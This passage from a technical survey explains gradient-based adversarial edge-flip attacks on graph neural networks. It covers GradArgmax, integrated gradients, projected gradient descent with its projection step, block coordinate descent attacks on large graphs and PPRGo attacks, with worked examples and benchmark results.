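The GCN formula works for any real numbers in $A$, not only 0 and 1, so the loss has a derivative even for a pair of nodes with no edge between them. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced GradArgmax, an early attack that uses this derivative. It gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, equal to 1 if they are linked and 0 if not, and differentiates the loss with respect to each coefficient. The attack can add a missing edge if its gradient is positive, or delete an existing edge if its gradient is negative. It can't use the other two combinations, which would require adding an edge that already exists or deleting one that doesn't. GradArgmax flips the pair with the largest usable gradient, updates the graph and repeats until the budget runs out.

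A faster version computes the gradient only once, on the clean graph, and flips all the highest-ranked pairs together. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, call it the Fast Gradient Attack and recommend it for quick prototyping. It ignores how one flip changes the value of another, which is also a problem for gradient-free searches.

Both versions treat the gradient at the current graph as a forecast for the whole flip. In the worked example for Nettack, this forecast was far too high when the attacker linked the target to an isolated node. The slope of the surrogate loss falls steadily as the weight of the new edge grows:

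| Weight of the new edge | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss | 3.47 | 1.75 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

In all, the full edge raises the loss by 1.22.

Here the gradient is wrong only in size, but it can also have the wrong sign, as Zügner and colleagues found, or miss an effect altogether. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019; a different group from the one behind SGC) illustrate the last problem with a single ReLU unit. When its input rises from 0 to 1, so does its output, but the gradient computed at 0 is 0.

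An attacker who has to work on a surrogate faces a further source of error, because the surrogate's gradients vary with its random starting weights. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, retrained the same surrogate 500 times from random starting weights and recorded the gradients of two edges. One averaged about 0.007 and the other about 0.004, and flipping the first did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the edges in the wrong order. A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem because they have the victim's weights.

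Even so, crude gradients often suffice, as the gradient attack's results on the citation graphs in 2018 showed.

### Averaging the gradient along the flip

If the slope changes during a flip, the natural repair is to measure it at several points and take the average. For one edge, with everything else held fixed, this is exact in the limit:

$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv}=\mathcal L(A_{uv}=1)-\mathcal L(A_{uv}=0).$$

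Liu and colleagues' approximation divides the interval into equal steps and averages the gradients at the end of each step. With 20 steps, it gives about 1.14 in the example above, close to the true 1.22.

For a single edge, averaging gradients takes more work than running the model once with the edge flipped, which gives the exact answer. Averaging is worthwhile only if one backward pass serves many edges. Liu and colleagues therefore shortlist the candidates with the largest ordinary gradients and move a batch of them from 0 to 1 together. This introduces a small error for edges that share a node, but such edges are rare in a random batch. The main weakness is the shortlist, which misses any edge whose gradient starts at zero or with the wrong sign. They also designed the method for poisoning, so their results do not measure its value against a fixed model.

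Wu and colleagues score edge flips with integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers introduced to explain the predictions of neural networks. It adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. For deletions, the path runs from an empty graph to the current graph. For additions, it runs between the current graph and one in which every pair of nodes is linked. Each path changes all its candidate edges together, so one set of backward passes scores them all. An edge's score is therefore its share of a much larger change, measured partly on graphs very unlike the real one, rather than the effect of flipping that edge alone. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object on similar grounds that the technique assumes continuous data and suits graphs poorly, though their concern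 is explanation rather than attack.

Wu and colleagues tested the scores on one target node and a GCN with fixed weights by removing each edge in turn and recording the change in the predicted probability. Most edges did not matter. Ordinary gradients gave nearly all of them some importance, while integrated gradients with 20 steps closely matched the measured changes. Wu and colleagues use more steps for nodes with small margins.

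Integrated gradients made the attack modestly stronger. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and integrated gradients in an attack that lowers the score of the winning class, using 100 random nodes per graph. After retraining, the GCN correctly classified 4% of the nodes on Cora with ordinary gradients and none with integrated gradients. The figures were 6% and 1% on Citeseer, and 4% and 1% on PolBlogs. The attack with ordinary gradients already caused nearly all the nodes to be misclassified, so this test could hardly have shown a large difference.

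### Searching among fractional graphs

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, take another route. They keep ordinary gradients but let the search itself pass through graphs with fractional edges. They describe an attack by a symmetric flip matrix $S$, in which $S_{uv}=1$ means that the attacker flips the pair $u,v$ and 0 means that the pair stays as it is. The altered graph is then

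$$A'=A+C\circ S,\qquad C=\bar A-A,\qquad \bar A=\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}-I-A.$$

The matrix $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$ contains only ones, so $\bar A$ has a 1 for every pair of different nodes without an edge. $C$ is therefore $+1$ where the attacker could add an edge, $-1$ where the attacker could delete one, and 0 on the diagonal. The symbol $\circ$ means entrywise multiplication. When $S_{uv}=1$, the formula gives $1-1=0$ for an existing edge and $0+1=1$ for a missing one.

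Each pair appears twice in $S$, so Xu and colleagues list the pairs once in a vector $s$. For the 2,708 papers of Cora, $s$ has 3,665,278 entries. The attack on a fixed model is

$$\min_{s}\;f(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum_i s_i\le\Delta,\quad s_i\in\{0,1\},$$

where $f$ is a surrogate loss that gets smaller as the predictions get worse. The relaxation replaces $\{0,1\}$ with the whole interval $[0,1]$. An entry of 0.3 then gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3, or reduces an existing edge to a weight of 0.7. The GCN runs on this weighted graph as usual, with each node's degree now the sum of its edge weights.

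Xu and colleagues call this a convex relaxation. The set of allowed vectors is convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed vectors is also allowed, but the loss of a GCN is not. Gradient descent can therefore settle in a local optimum, and a smoothly falling loss curve does not show that it has found the best attack.

#### The two losses

The total loss $f$ is a sum of one term $f_i$ per node. Let $Z_{i,c}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for node $i$, and $y_i$ the label that the attacker wants the model to miss. Xu and colleagues try two terms:

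$$f_i^{\mathrm{CE}}=\log Z_{i,y_i},\qquad f_i^{\mathrm{CW}}=\max\Big\{Z_{i,y_i}-\max_{c\ne y_i}Z_{i,c},\;-\kappa\Big\}.$$

The first loss is the negative cross-entropy. The second, adapted from a loss that Carlini and Wagner used against image classifiers, is the classification margin with a floor at $-\kappa$, where $\kappa\ge0$. Once the model misclassifies a node by a margin of $\kappa$, the attacker gains nothing by widening that margin.

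Cross-entropy is unbounded, so when many nodes share a budget, an attack can waste edge flips on nodes that are already misclassified. Lowering the true-class probability of such a node from 0.3 to 0.1 raises cross-entropy by 1.10. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 for a correctly classified node may well change the predicted label, but raises cross-entropy by only 0.41. Later attacks on very large graphs use losses designed to avoid this waste.

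Xu and colleagues' attack uses a separately trained model's predicted labels for the test nodes instead of the true labels, which the attacker is not given.

#### The gradient step and the projection

Each iteration starts with an ordinary step of gradient descent,

$$a=s^{(t-1)}-\eta_t\nabla f\big(s^{(t-1)}\big).$$

In their experiments, Xu and colleagues run 200 iterations with step sizes $\eta_t=200/\sqrt t$. The signs in $C$ account for whether a flip adds or deletes an edge, so a larger $s_i$ always means more of a flip. The attack computes each gradient on the current fractional graph, so it can respond when the slope flattens as an edge's weight grows. It can also shrink an entry it raised earlier, whereas a greedy attack normally keeps its flips.

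The step usually breaks the rules. Some entries of $a$ fall outside $[0,1]$, or their sum exceeds the budget. The projection replaces $a$ with the nearest allowed vector:

$$\min_s\;\tfrac12\|s-a\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \textstyle\sum_i s_i\le\Delta,\quad 0\le s_i\le1.$$

To solve this, Xu and colleagues attach a multiplier $\mu\ge0$ to the budget, which acts as a price per unit of flip. Up to a constant, the objective becomes $\sum_i\big(\tfrac12(s_i-a_i)^2+\mu s_i\big)$, and each entry now has its own separate problem. Setting the derivative $s_i-a_i+\mu$ to zero gives $s_i=a_i-\mu$, and the limits on $s_i$ then clip this value:

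$$s_i=\min\{1,\max\{0,\;a_i-\mu\}\}.$$

The remaining optimality conditions are $\sum_i s_i\le\Delta$ and $\mu\big(\sum_i s_i-\Delta\big)=0$. The second means that either $\mu=0$ or the attack uses the whole budget. If clipping $a$ to $[0,1]$ satisfies the budget, then $\mu=0$ and the clipped vector is the projection. Otherwise, $\mu$ must be the positive number that makes the clipped entries add up to exactly $\Delta$.

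Suppose a gradient step gives $a=(0.9,\,0.7,\,0.4,\,0.1)$ and the budget is 1. The sum is 2.1, so the projection must remove 1.1. Spreading this equally would mean $\mu=0.275$, but the last entry would then be negative. With that entry at zero, the other three have to fall from 2.0 to 1, which gives $\mu=1/3$ and

$$s=(0.567,\;0.367,\;0.067,\;0).$$

Dividing every entry by 2.1 would also meet the budget, but the result lies further from $a$ and keeps all four candidates, whereas subtracting a constant removes the weak ones.

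With millions of entries, guessing which ones will end at zero is impractical. But the sum of the clipped entries can only fall as $\mu$ rises, so bisection finds the right value. At $\mu=\max_i a_i$ every entry is 0, and at $\mu=\min_i a_i-1$ every entry is 1, so the right value lies between the two. In the example, this interval is from −0.9 to 0.9. The midpoint 0 gives a sum of 2.1, which is too large. The next midpoint, 0.45, gives 0.70, which is too small, and 0.225 gives 1.325. Eleven halvings locate $\mu$ to within 0.001. Geisler and colleagues also cap the number of halvings, because rounding errors can cause problems on very large graphs.

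The projection works poorly with a loss that has a floor. Once a misclassified node's loss term reaches the floor, the edges that affect only that node receive no gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from their weights. The weights shrink until the node is correctly classified again, and then they grow back. Geisler and colleagues suggest this as one reason such nodes can hover around the decision boundary instead of staying misclassified.

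Mujkanovic and colleagues found that starting the optimization with no flips can cause convergence problems, so they sometimes start from the flips that another attack produced.

### Returning to a binary graph

After the last iteration, $s$ still contains fractions, but the attacker must either flip a pair or leave it unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore flip each pair $i$ independently with probability $s_i$. They repeat this 20 times and keep the most damaging draw that respects the budget.

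Repeated sampling is necessary because the projection enforces the budget only on average. In the example, the expected number of flips is exactly 1, but a single draw contains no flip 26% of the time, one flip 50% of the time and more than one, which breaks the budget, 24% of the time. Twenty draws almost certainly include a valid one that flips only the first candidate. The third candidate, with a probability of 0.067, appears on its own in only about 31% of such batches, so the attacker would usually miss it if it were the best single flip.

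For a budget of several hundred flips, nearly half of all draws can exceed the limit, and a valid draw often leaves some of the budget unused. Later versions change this step. Geisler and colleagues replace the first random draw with the $\Delta$ largest entries, which guarantees a valid solution. Mujkanovic and colleagues compare 100 valid draws. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) takes the largest entries without sampling.

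### What the relaxation loses

No rounding method can guarantee that the binary graph is as damaging as the fractional one. Suppose the Nettack example had four identical isolated nodes instead of one, each with words that strongly favour another class, and the attacker had a budget of one flip. If these are the only candidates, projected gradient descent gives each an entry of 0.25.

| Graph | Surrogate loss of the target |
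|---|---|
| No change | −1.12 |
| Four edges of weight 0.25 | +0.99 |
| One whole edge | +0.09 |
| Average over random draws | −0.05 |

On the fractional graph, the attack seems to succeed by a wide margin. The best attack that the attacker can carry out barely succeeds, and the average draw fails, even counting draws that exceed the budget. This gap arises because each additional fraction of an edge does less damage than the last. The first quarter of an edge does about half the damage of the whole edge, so the attacker does more damage in the relaxed problem by spreading the budget thinly over many edges.

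This is an extreme case, with one target, one flip and perfectly matched candidates. With a large shared budget, many entries may end near 0 or 1, and rounding then weakens the attack less. But only the accuracy on the binary graph shows how strong an attack is, not the loss on the fractional graph. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the gap between results on the two graphs, and Mujkanovic and colleagues name this gap and poor scaling as the method's two biggest drawbacks.

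### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Xu and colleagues trained a GCN with 140 labelled papers on Cora and 120 on Citeseer, then attacked it with its weights fixed. They measured misclassification on 1,000 test papers and repeated the experiment on five random splits. The attacker could make flips totalling up to 5% of the graph's edge count across all nodes, or about 270 on Cora.

| Attack | Misclassified, Cora | Misclassified, Citeseer |
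|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy gradient | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE ("delete edges internally, connect externally") removes links within classes and adds links between classes without using the model. It has almost no effect here. Random links between classes did far more harm in the 2018 experiments, where each target received more flips than it had neighbours. Here there is about one flip for every ten papers, so the choice of which links to flip matters much more.

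Meta-Self attacks models that the victim retrains after the graph changes, and it does less well when the weights stay fixed. The greedy attack is the same method without the retraining, so it is a fairer comparison for PGD. On Cora, PGD adds 9.8 percentage points of error and the greedy attack adds 7.0. On Citeseer, PGD adds up to 8.2 points and the greedy attack adds 5.7.

On Cora, 9.8 points means 98 more misclassified papers among the 1,000 in the test set, or one for nearly every three edges flipped. That count probably understates the damage, since the loss in the formula covers every node in the graph and some flips may have caused misclassifications outside the test set.

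Larger budgets bring diminishing returns. In a second experiment on Cora, PGD with cross-entropy raised misclassification from 18.1% to 27.9% with a budget of 5% of edges, 32.7% with 10%, 36.7% with 15% and 40.2% with 20%. The first 5% therefore raised misclassification more than the next 10% did. An attack that targets the most fragile nodes first would produce this pattern, although cross-entropy is not designed to target them.

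PGD's lead over greedy search is less certain than the 2019 table suggests. Geisler and colleagues later ran both kinds of attack on Citeseer with the same losses. The table of their results gives the accuracy of a plain GCN after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Budget, share of edges | Greedy, cross-entropy | PGD, cross-entropy | Greedy, Carlini-Wagner | PGD, Carlini-Wagner |
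|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.1% | 67.7% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 64.3% | 60.2% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 57.0% | 56.5% | 50.0% | 59.7% |

With cross-entropy, the two methods are nearly tied. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, the greedy attack is clearly stronger, by almost 10 points at the largest budget, which fits the explanation that nodes stay near the boundary. The two papers set up the greedy attack differently, and Xu and colleagues' setup may account for part of the lead they reported.

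The evidence for PGD is better when the victim is not a plain GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked an ordinary GCN and seven models with defenses, adapting each attack to its victim and using other losses. PGD produced most of their strongest global evasion attacks. However, the other gradient-based attack in that comparison was the Fast Gradient Attack, which chooses all its flips in one step and is easier to beat than a greedy search that updates the gradient after every flip.

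### Attacking a single node

The same method can attack a single node $v$. The attacker replaces the sum of losses with $f_v$ and fixes every entry of $s$ at zero except those for pairs that include $v$. On Cora, this leaves 2,707 entries instead of 3.7 million. The gradient step, projection and sampling stay the same. An influencer attack differs only in which entries may change.

Xu and colleagues mention this restriction but report no experiments with it. They set row $i$ of $S$ to zero for every node $i$ that is not a target. Because $S$ is symmetric, this would forbid every flip when there is only one target, so they presumably mean that at least one end of each flipped pair must be a target.

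Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PGD on single nodes, with targets that had between 1 and 25 links and budgets of up to twice the target's degree. A greedy search that ran the victim model on every possible single flip was usually the strongest attack, and PGD and Nettack rarely beat it. This is not surprising for a budget of a few flips, because there are few enough candidates to score exactly and a rounding error in one flip can decide the outcome.

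### The memory cost

A global attack needs an entry of $s$, and a gradient, for every pair of nodes. The projection sets many of these entries to zero, but the attacker still needs their gradients to determine which ones to increase in the next iteration. Memory therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes, even if the graph has few edges.

Geisler and colleagues give the size of the full adjacency matrix at four bytes per entry:

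| Graph | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB |
| Products | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB |
| Papers100M | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB |

An attack needs several times more memory than the adjacency matrix itself, since it must also store gradients and intermediate results of the same size. On PubMed, with fewer than 20,000 papers, Geisler and colleagues put the total at around 20 GB. For ogbn-arxiv, the matrix alone is larger than the memory of most single GPUs, so attacks on graphs of that size work on a random block of node pairs at a time.

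## Attacks on graphs with millions of nodes

Ordinary projected gradient descent needs too much memory to run on large graphs. The full adjacency matrix of ogbn-arxiv takes about 115 GB, while a list of its existing edges takes only 23 MB. Geisler and colleagues estimate that a complete attack on this graph would need around 1 TB. Extrapolating from PubMed, they estimate that an attack on Papers100M would need about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

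If the attacker stores only the existing edges, a missing edge has no entry to differentiate, so the attacker gets gradients for deletions but not for additions. Li and colleagues point out that GradArgmax has this limitation when it runs on a sparse matrix. The attacker therefore has to store some missing edges too, without knowing in advance which ones are worth storing.

### Searching a random block of edges

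Geisler and colleagues search a small random sample of node pairs and keep replacing the pairs that turn out to be useless. They call the method projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), after an older technique in numerical optimization that updates a random block of variables at a time. It works as follows:

1. Draw a block of $b$ random node pairs and give each a flip value of almost zero.
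2. Run the model on the existing edges plus the fractional flips in the block, and compute gradients for the pairs in the block only.
3. Take a gradient step and project the result back onto the budget, as in ordinary projected gradient descent.
4. Keep the pairs whose flip values are still above zero and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half the values are above zero, keep only the largest half of the block.
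5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several hundred iterations. Then stop replacing pairs and refine the remaining flip values with shrinking steps.
6. Go back to the iteration with the highest loss and draw a binary graph that respects the budget.

The earlier projection example ended with the flip values 0.567, 0.367, 0.067 and 0. If those four pairs were the whole block, more than half of them (three) would be above zero, so PR-BCD would keep the first two and replace the other two with new random pairs.

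Excluding the memory used by the victim model, memory use now grows with the size of the block instead of the square of the number of nodes. If the block contained every pair and never changed, the method would be ordinary projected gradient descent. On ogbn-arxiv, with a block of 10 million pairs, the attack used 4.3 GB, and 500 iterations took about 13 minutes by the slower of the two timings Geisler and colleagues give.

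The search covers only some of the possible pairs. Geisler and colleagues replace pairs during the first 400 iterations, so even if they replaced the whole block every time, they would see at most about 4 billion pairs, or 28% of those in ogbn-arxiv and 0.13% of those in Products. The attack still works, probably because it needs only good edges, not the best ones. In a block of 10 million pairs, each paper in ogbn-arxiv has an average of 118 candidate partners, many of which will belong to other classes. Geisler and colleagues found that block size made little difference over a wide range on small graphs. It mattered more on larger graphs, although more iterations could make up for a smaller block.

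The greedy variant, GR-BCD, makes whole flips instead of fractional ones. It divides the budget evenly over the iterations. In each iteration, it flips the pairs with the largest gradients in the block and draws new candidates. On ogbn-arxiv, a budget of 5% of the edges spread over 500 iterations gives about 117 flips per iteration. GR-BCD needs no step size, and its block can be smaller than the total budget, whereas PR-BCD's block must hold all its final flips at once. However, GR-BCD rarely undoes a flip that later turns out to be a poor choice.

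### Spending a shared budget on the right nodes

An attack that can search a large graph can still fail if it maximizes the wrong quantity. In several experiments by Geisler and colleagues, cross-entropy rose throughout the attack, but accuracy first fell and then recovered almost to its original level because the attack was increasing the loss on nodes that were already misclassified.

The two-class case shows why. Let $m$ be the raw score of the true class minus that of the other class, so that the model gives the true class the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The gradient for an edge is the edge's effect on $m$ multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to $m$. For cross-entropy, this sensitivity is

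$$\left|\frac{d(-\log p)}{dm}\right|=1-p .$$

A node whose true class has probability $p=0.01$ is already misclassified, but the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to its margin still has magnitude 0.99. For a node with $p=0.55$, which a small change could misclassify, the magnitude is only 0.45. If one edge flip could shift either margin by the same amount, an attack that follows this gradient would choose the first node and gain no new misclassification.

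Geisler and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the tanh margin, $-\tanh(m)$. The function tanh is steep around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1, so the pull is

$$\left|\frac{d(-\tanh m)}{dm}\right|=1-\tanh^2 m .$$

This is about 0.0004 at $p=0.01$ and 0.96 at $p=0.55$. With more than two classes, $m$ is the true class's score minus the highest other score. The next table compares four losses. Masked cross-entropy, also from Geisler and colleagues, is cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes. The table omits its averaging factor. For the Carlini-Wagner loss, it uses the version on raw scores with a floor of zero.

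| Probability of the true class | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Tanh margin | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

The Carlini-Wagner loss ignores misclassified nodes, but its gradient is as large for a node with $p=0.99$ as for one with $p=0.55$. An attack can therefore use flips on confident nodes without changing any of their labels. Masked cross-entropy gives larger gradients to nodes nearer the decision boundary, but the gradient drops to zero as soon as a node crosses it. With projected gradient descent, such nodes hover around the boundary, as they do with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The tanh margin still has a substantial gradient at $p=0.45$, which moves the node well past the boundary before the gradient fades.

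A GCN's accuracies on Cora-ML after attacks with a budget of 10% of edges fit this account. Without an attack, its accuracy is 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy attack | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Masked cross-entropy doubles the damage of the greedy attack, from 9.1 to 18.6 percentage points, but does not strengthen projected gradient descent. The tanh margin loss strengthens both attacks.

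Geisler and colleagues also prove that attacking nodes in order of their margins, smallest first, is optimal if the receptive fields of the attacked nodes don't overlap and if the number of flips a node needs depends only on its margin and grows with it. Under these assumptions, replacing a node in the plan with one that has a smaller margin never requires more flips. The second assumption is doubtful in general, because a node with many links needs more flips than a node with few links and the same margin. This may matter little for small budgets. On Cora-ML, a single flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins.

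Focusing on nodes near the decision boundary is less useful once the budget is large enough to change the predictions for confidently classified nodes too. On ogbn-arxiv, a loss that also targets confident nodes was slightly more effective than the tanh margin loss at budgets above 7.5% of edges.

### Global attacks on five graphs

Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD with the tanh margin and GR-BCD with masked cross-entropy. The table gives a GCN's accuracy before and after each attack, including the random baseline DICE.

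| Graph | No attack | DICE, 10% of edges | GR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 5% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 80.9% | 62.2% | 71.3% | 64.5% |
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 70.2% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 56.8% |
| PubMed | 78.1% | 75.1% | 59.2% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.6% | 67.1% | 29.2% | 35.1% | 23.5% |
| Products | 75.1% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 49.5% | 46.5% |

On Cora-ML, searching in blocks doesn't weaken the attack. PR-BCD reduces accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for projected gradient descent over the full matrix. The same comparison can't be run on ogbn-arxiv or Products because the full version doesn't fit in memory, so nobody knows how much a complete search would strengthen the attack there.

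The greedy variant, GR-BCD, is stronger than PR-BCD on the three small graphs and weaker on the two large ones. It is also weaker against models other than a plain GCN. In direct attacks on a model that averages over neighbours chosen by PageRank, with a budget of 10% of Cora-ML's edges, GR-BCD reduced accuracy to 70.3% and PR-BCD reduced it to 64.5%. Geisler and colleagues conclude that for a plain GCN, the gradient on the clean graph already predicts the effect of a flip very well, so the ability to revise earlier choices matters mainly for other models.

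On Products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered the GCN's accuracy below 60%, roughly that of a network that ignores the edges. The attack therefore cancelled the 15 points that the edges normally add. It took about 1.2 million flips, or one for every two products. Just training a three-layer GCN on Products takes about 30 GB of memory, so Geisler and colleagues had to discard intermediate results during the attack and recompute them when needed.

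### Attacks on one node in a large graph

An attack on a single node has fewer candidate edge flips, and Li and colleagues had already used this in 2020 to attack the Reddit graph, which was too large for Nettack. Their simplified gradient-based attack (SGA) takes SGC as its surrogate and uses only the target's two-hop neighbourhood, which is the whole receptive field of a two-layer SGC. The result is exact as long as SGA uses each node's degree in the full graph.

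The cut-out alone offers few useful edges to add, so SGA looks for new neighbours outside it. It takes the class that the surrogate ranks second most likely for the target and computes the gradient for a link between the target and each node of that class. It keeps only as many of these nodes as there are flips in the budget. It then repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient and, whenever this links the target to a new node, adds that node's neighbours to the cut-out.

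Li and colleagues also divide the surrogate's scores by 5 before the softmax. Without this, the surrogate often gives its top class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient vanishes.

SGA took 0.02 seconds per target on PubMed, almost 2,000 times faster than Nettack. A retrained GCN classified 2.0% of the targets correctly after SGA and 3.4% after Nettack. On Reddit, SGA took 12 seconds per target and lowered the GCN's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.4%. It was slower there because Reddit's high mean degree makes even a two-hop neighbourhood large.

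PR-BCD can also attack a single node if the block contains only pairs that include the target. Geisler and colleagues used a GCN with fixed weights to compare it with both older attacks. They chose 40 targets per run the same way as the 2018 Nettack experiments and set each target's budget to a share of its degree. The table gives the percentage of targets whose prediction changed.

| Graph | Attack | 25% of degree | 50% | 100% |
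|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | PR-BCD | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Cora-ML | Nettack | 37% | 53% | 92% |
| Cora-ML | SGA | 36% | 51% | 82% |
| Citeseer | PR-BCD | 42% | 66% | 85% |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 43% | 67% | 86% |
| Citeseer | SGA | 34% | 50% | 72% |
| ogbn-arxiv | PR-BCD | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| ogbn-arxiv | SGA | 58% | 90% | 98% |

The columns cover partly different sets of nodes, because a node can be a target only if its budget allows at least one flip. At a 25% budget, only nodes with four or more links qualify.

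Geisler and colleagues judge PR-BCD slightly stronger than Nettack for every model and budget. Their figures support this on Cora-ML but not for the GCN on Citeseer, where Nettack leads by one target out of 120 at each budget. For a GCN on a small graph, the two attacks are about equally strong, and PR-BCD's main advantages are that it scales to large graphs and does not rely on a linear surrogate.

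PR-BCD's lead over SGA is larger, and much of it comes from SGA computing its flips on a surrogate model, SGC. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of 25% of the target node's degree, PR-BCD leads by 34 percentage points when the victim is a GCN but by only 8 when the victim is SGC itself. Geisler and colleagues attribute the remaining lead to SGA's restricted choice of edges.

Ngo and colleagues found the opposite order on ogbn-arxiv. With one flip per target, SGA made a GCN misclassify 36.7% of the targets and PR-BCD 23.3%. With five flips, the figures were 58.7% and 39.3%. Against GraphSAGE, PR-BCD at five flips reached only 28.0%, less than a simple baseline that picks nodes by their degree and features. SGA's lead on the GCN can hardly be explained by the fact that PR-BCD's flips were computed on a surrogate GCN instead of the victim, since SGA also used a surrogate, and one less similar to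 the victim. On Cora and Citeseer, the same PR-BCD setup was the strongest of seven attacks on a GCN at every budget. The reversal could come from the targets, which included many high-degree nodes, or from the search settings, but neither study tests this.

### Reaching 111 million nodes

A GCN with several layers becomes the bottleneck on the largest graphs, because the receptive field of one node can cover much of the graph. For Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked PPRGo, a graph neural network built for very large graphs. PPRGo computes a vector from each node's own features. To classify a node, it then combines the vectors of the $k$ nodes with the highest personalized PageRank scores in a single step, weighting each vector by its score.

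The scores form a matrix

$$\Pi=\alpha M^{-1},\qquad M=I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A,$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that the random walk jumps back to its start and $D$ holds the degrees. One flip can change every score that the target uses, and inverting $M$ again for each candidate would be hopeless. But an attack on the target's incoming edges changes only one row of $M$, row $i$. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse after such a change without a new inversion:

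$$\Pi_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha\left(M^{-1}_{i,:}-\frac{M^{-1}_{ii}\,v^{\top}M^{-1}}{1+v^{\top}M^{-1}_{:,i}}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the change in row $i$ of $M$, which equals $-(1-\alpha)$ times the difference between the new and old rows of $D^{-1}A$. The definition of $\Pi$ requires the factor $-(1-\alpha)$, but the published formula for $v$ omits it. Since $v$ is zero except at the target's neighbours and the candidates in the block, and each row of the stored score matrix has at most $k$ entries, the computation grows with $b\cdot k$ and not with the number of nodes. The formula is differentiable, so the attacker can get gradients through PPRGo and doesn't need a surrogate.

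Suppose $\alpha=0.15$ and the target averages over one neighbour that leads nowhere else. The target's own vector has a weight of 0.15 and the neighbour's has 0.85. Adding a false neighbour of the same kind gives each neighbour a weight of 0.425. Unlike in a GCN, the false neighbour's degree doesn't reduce its weight.

On Papers100M, the attack needed only a block of 2,500 candidates and 30 iterations, so its search covered at most 75,000 of the 111 million possible neighbours. It used less than 3 GB of memory and took at most 15 seconds per iteration, or about seven minutes per target. With a budget of 25% of the target's degree, it changed the prediction for 92.5% of the targets. On Products, its success rate was 86% against PPRGo and 95% against a GCN, compared with 23% for DICE against the GCN.

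The Papers100M experiment is statistically the weakest of these tests. Geisler and colleagues ran it once, with 40 targets per budget. The success rate fell from 92.5% to 87.5% when the budget doubled from a quarter to half of the target's degree. This difference of two targets is well within chance, especially as the targets can differ between budgets.

### Does size itself make a graph fragile?

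Geisler and colleagues noticed that predictions on the large graphs seemed easier to change. With a budget of 25% of the target's degree, PR-BCD changed 32% of PPRGo's predictions on Cora-ML, 86% on Products and 92.5% on Papers100M. For a GCN, the rate rose from 38% on Cora-ML to 92% on ogbn-arxiv and 95% on Products. They call this a trend and leave a rigorous study for later.

The local results show that these large graphs are fragile, but they don't show that size is the cause. In the global attacks, accuracy loss didn't closely follow graph size. With a budget of 10% of edges, the GCN lost 22% of its original accuracy on Cora-ML, 21% on PubMed, 67% on ogbn-arxiv and 38% on Products. PubMed was no more fragile than Cora-ML despite having seven times as many nodes, and Products was much less fragile than ogbn-arxiv despite having 14 times as many.

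Several other things changed along with size. Only 29% of the nodes in ogbn-arxiv are test nodes, but the budget counts all edges, so the attacker had about 2.4 flips per test node, compared with roughly 0.3 on Cora-ML. Part of that difference is justified because papers in ogbn-arxiv have more links, which dilutes the effect of each flip, but the small test set still favours the attacker. The GCNs on ogbn-arxiv and Products had three layers, which lets each flip influence more nodes. The large graphs also have continuous features, and ogbn-arxiv has 40 classes compared with seven in Cora-ML, so a paper there is close to more wrong classes.

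Budgets set relative to degree complicate the local comparison too, because they allow more flips per target in graphs with more links. When Ngo and colleagues gave every target the same number of flips, the trend disappeared, and whether larger graphs seemed more fragile depended on the attack. With one flip against a GCN, SGA's success rate rose from 26.3% on Cora to 34.3% on PubMed and 36.7% on ogbn-arxiv, while PR-BCD's fell from 32.1% to 29.6% and 23.3%.

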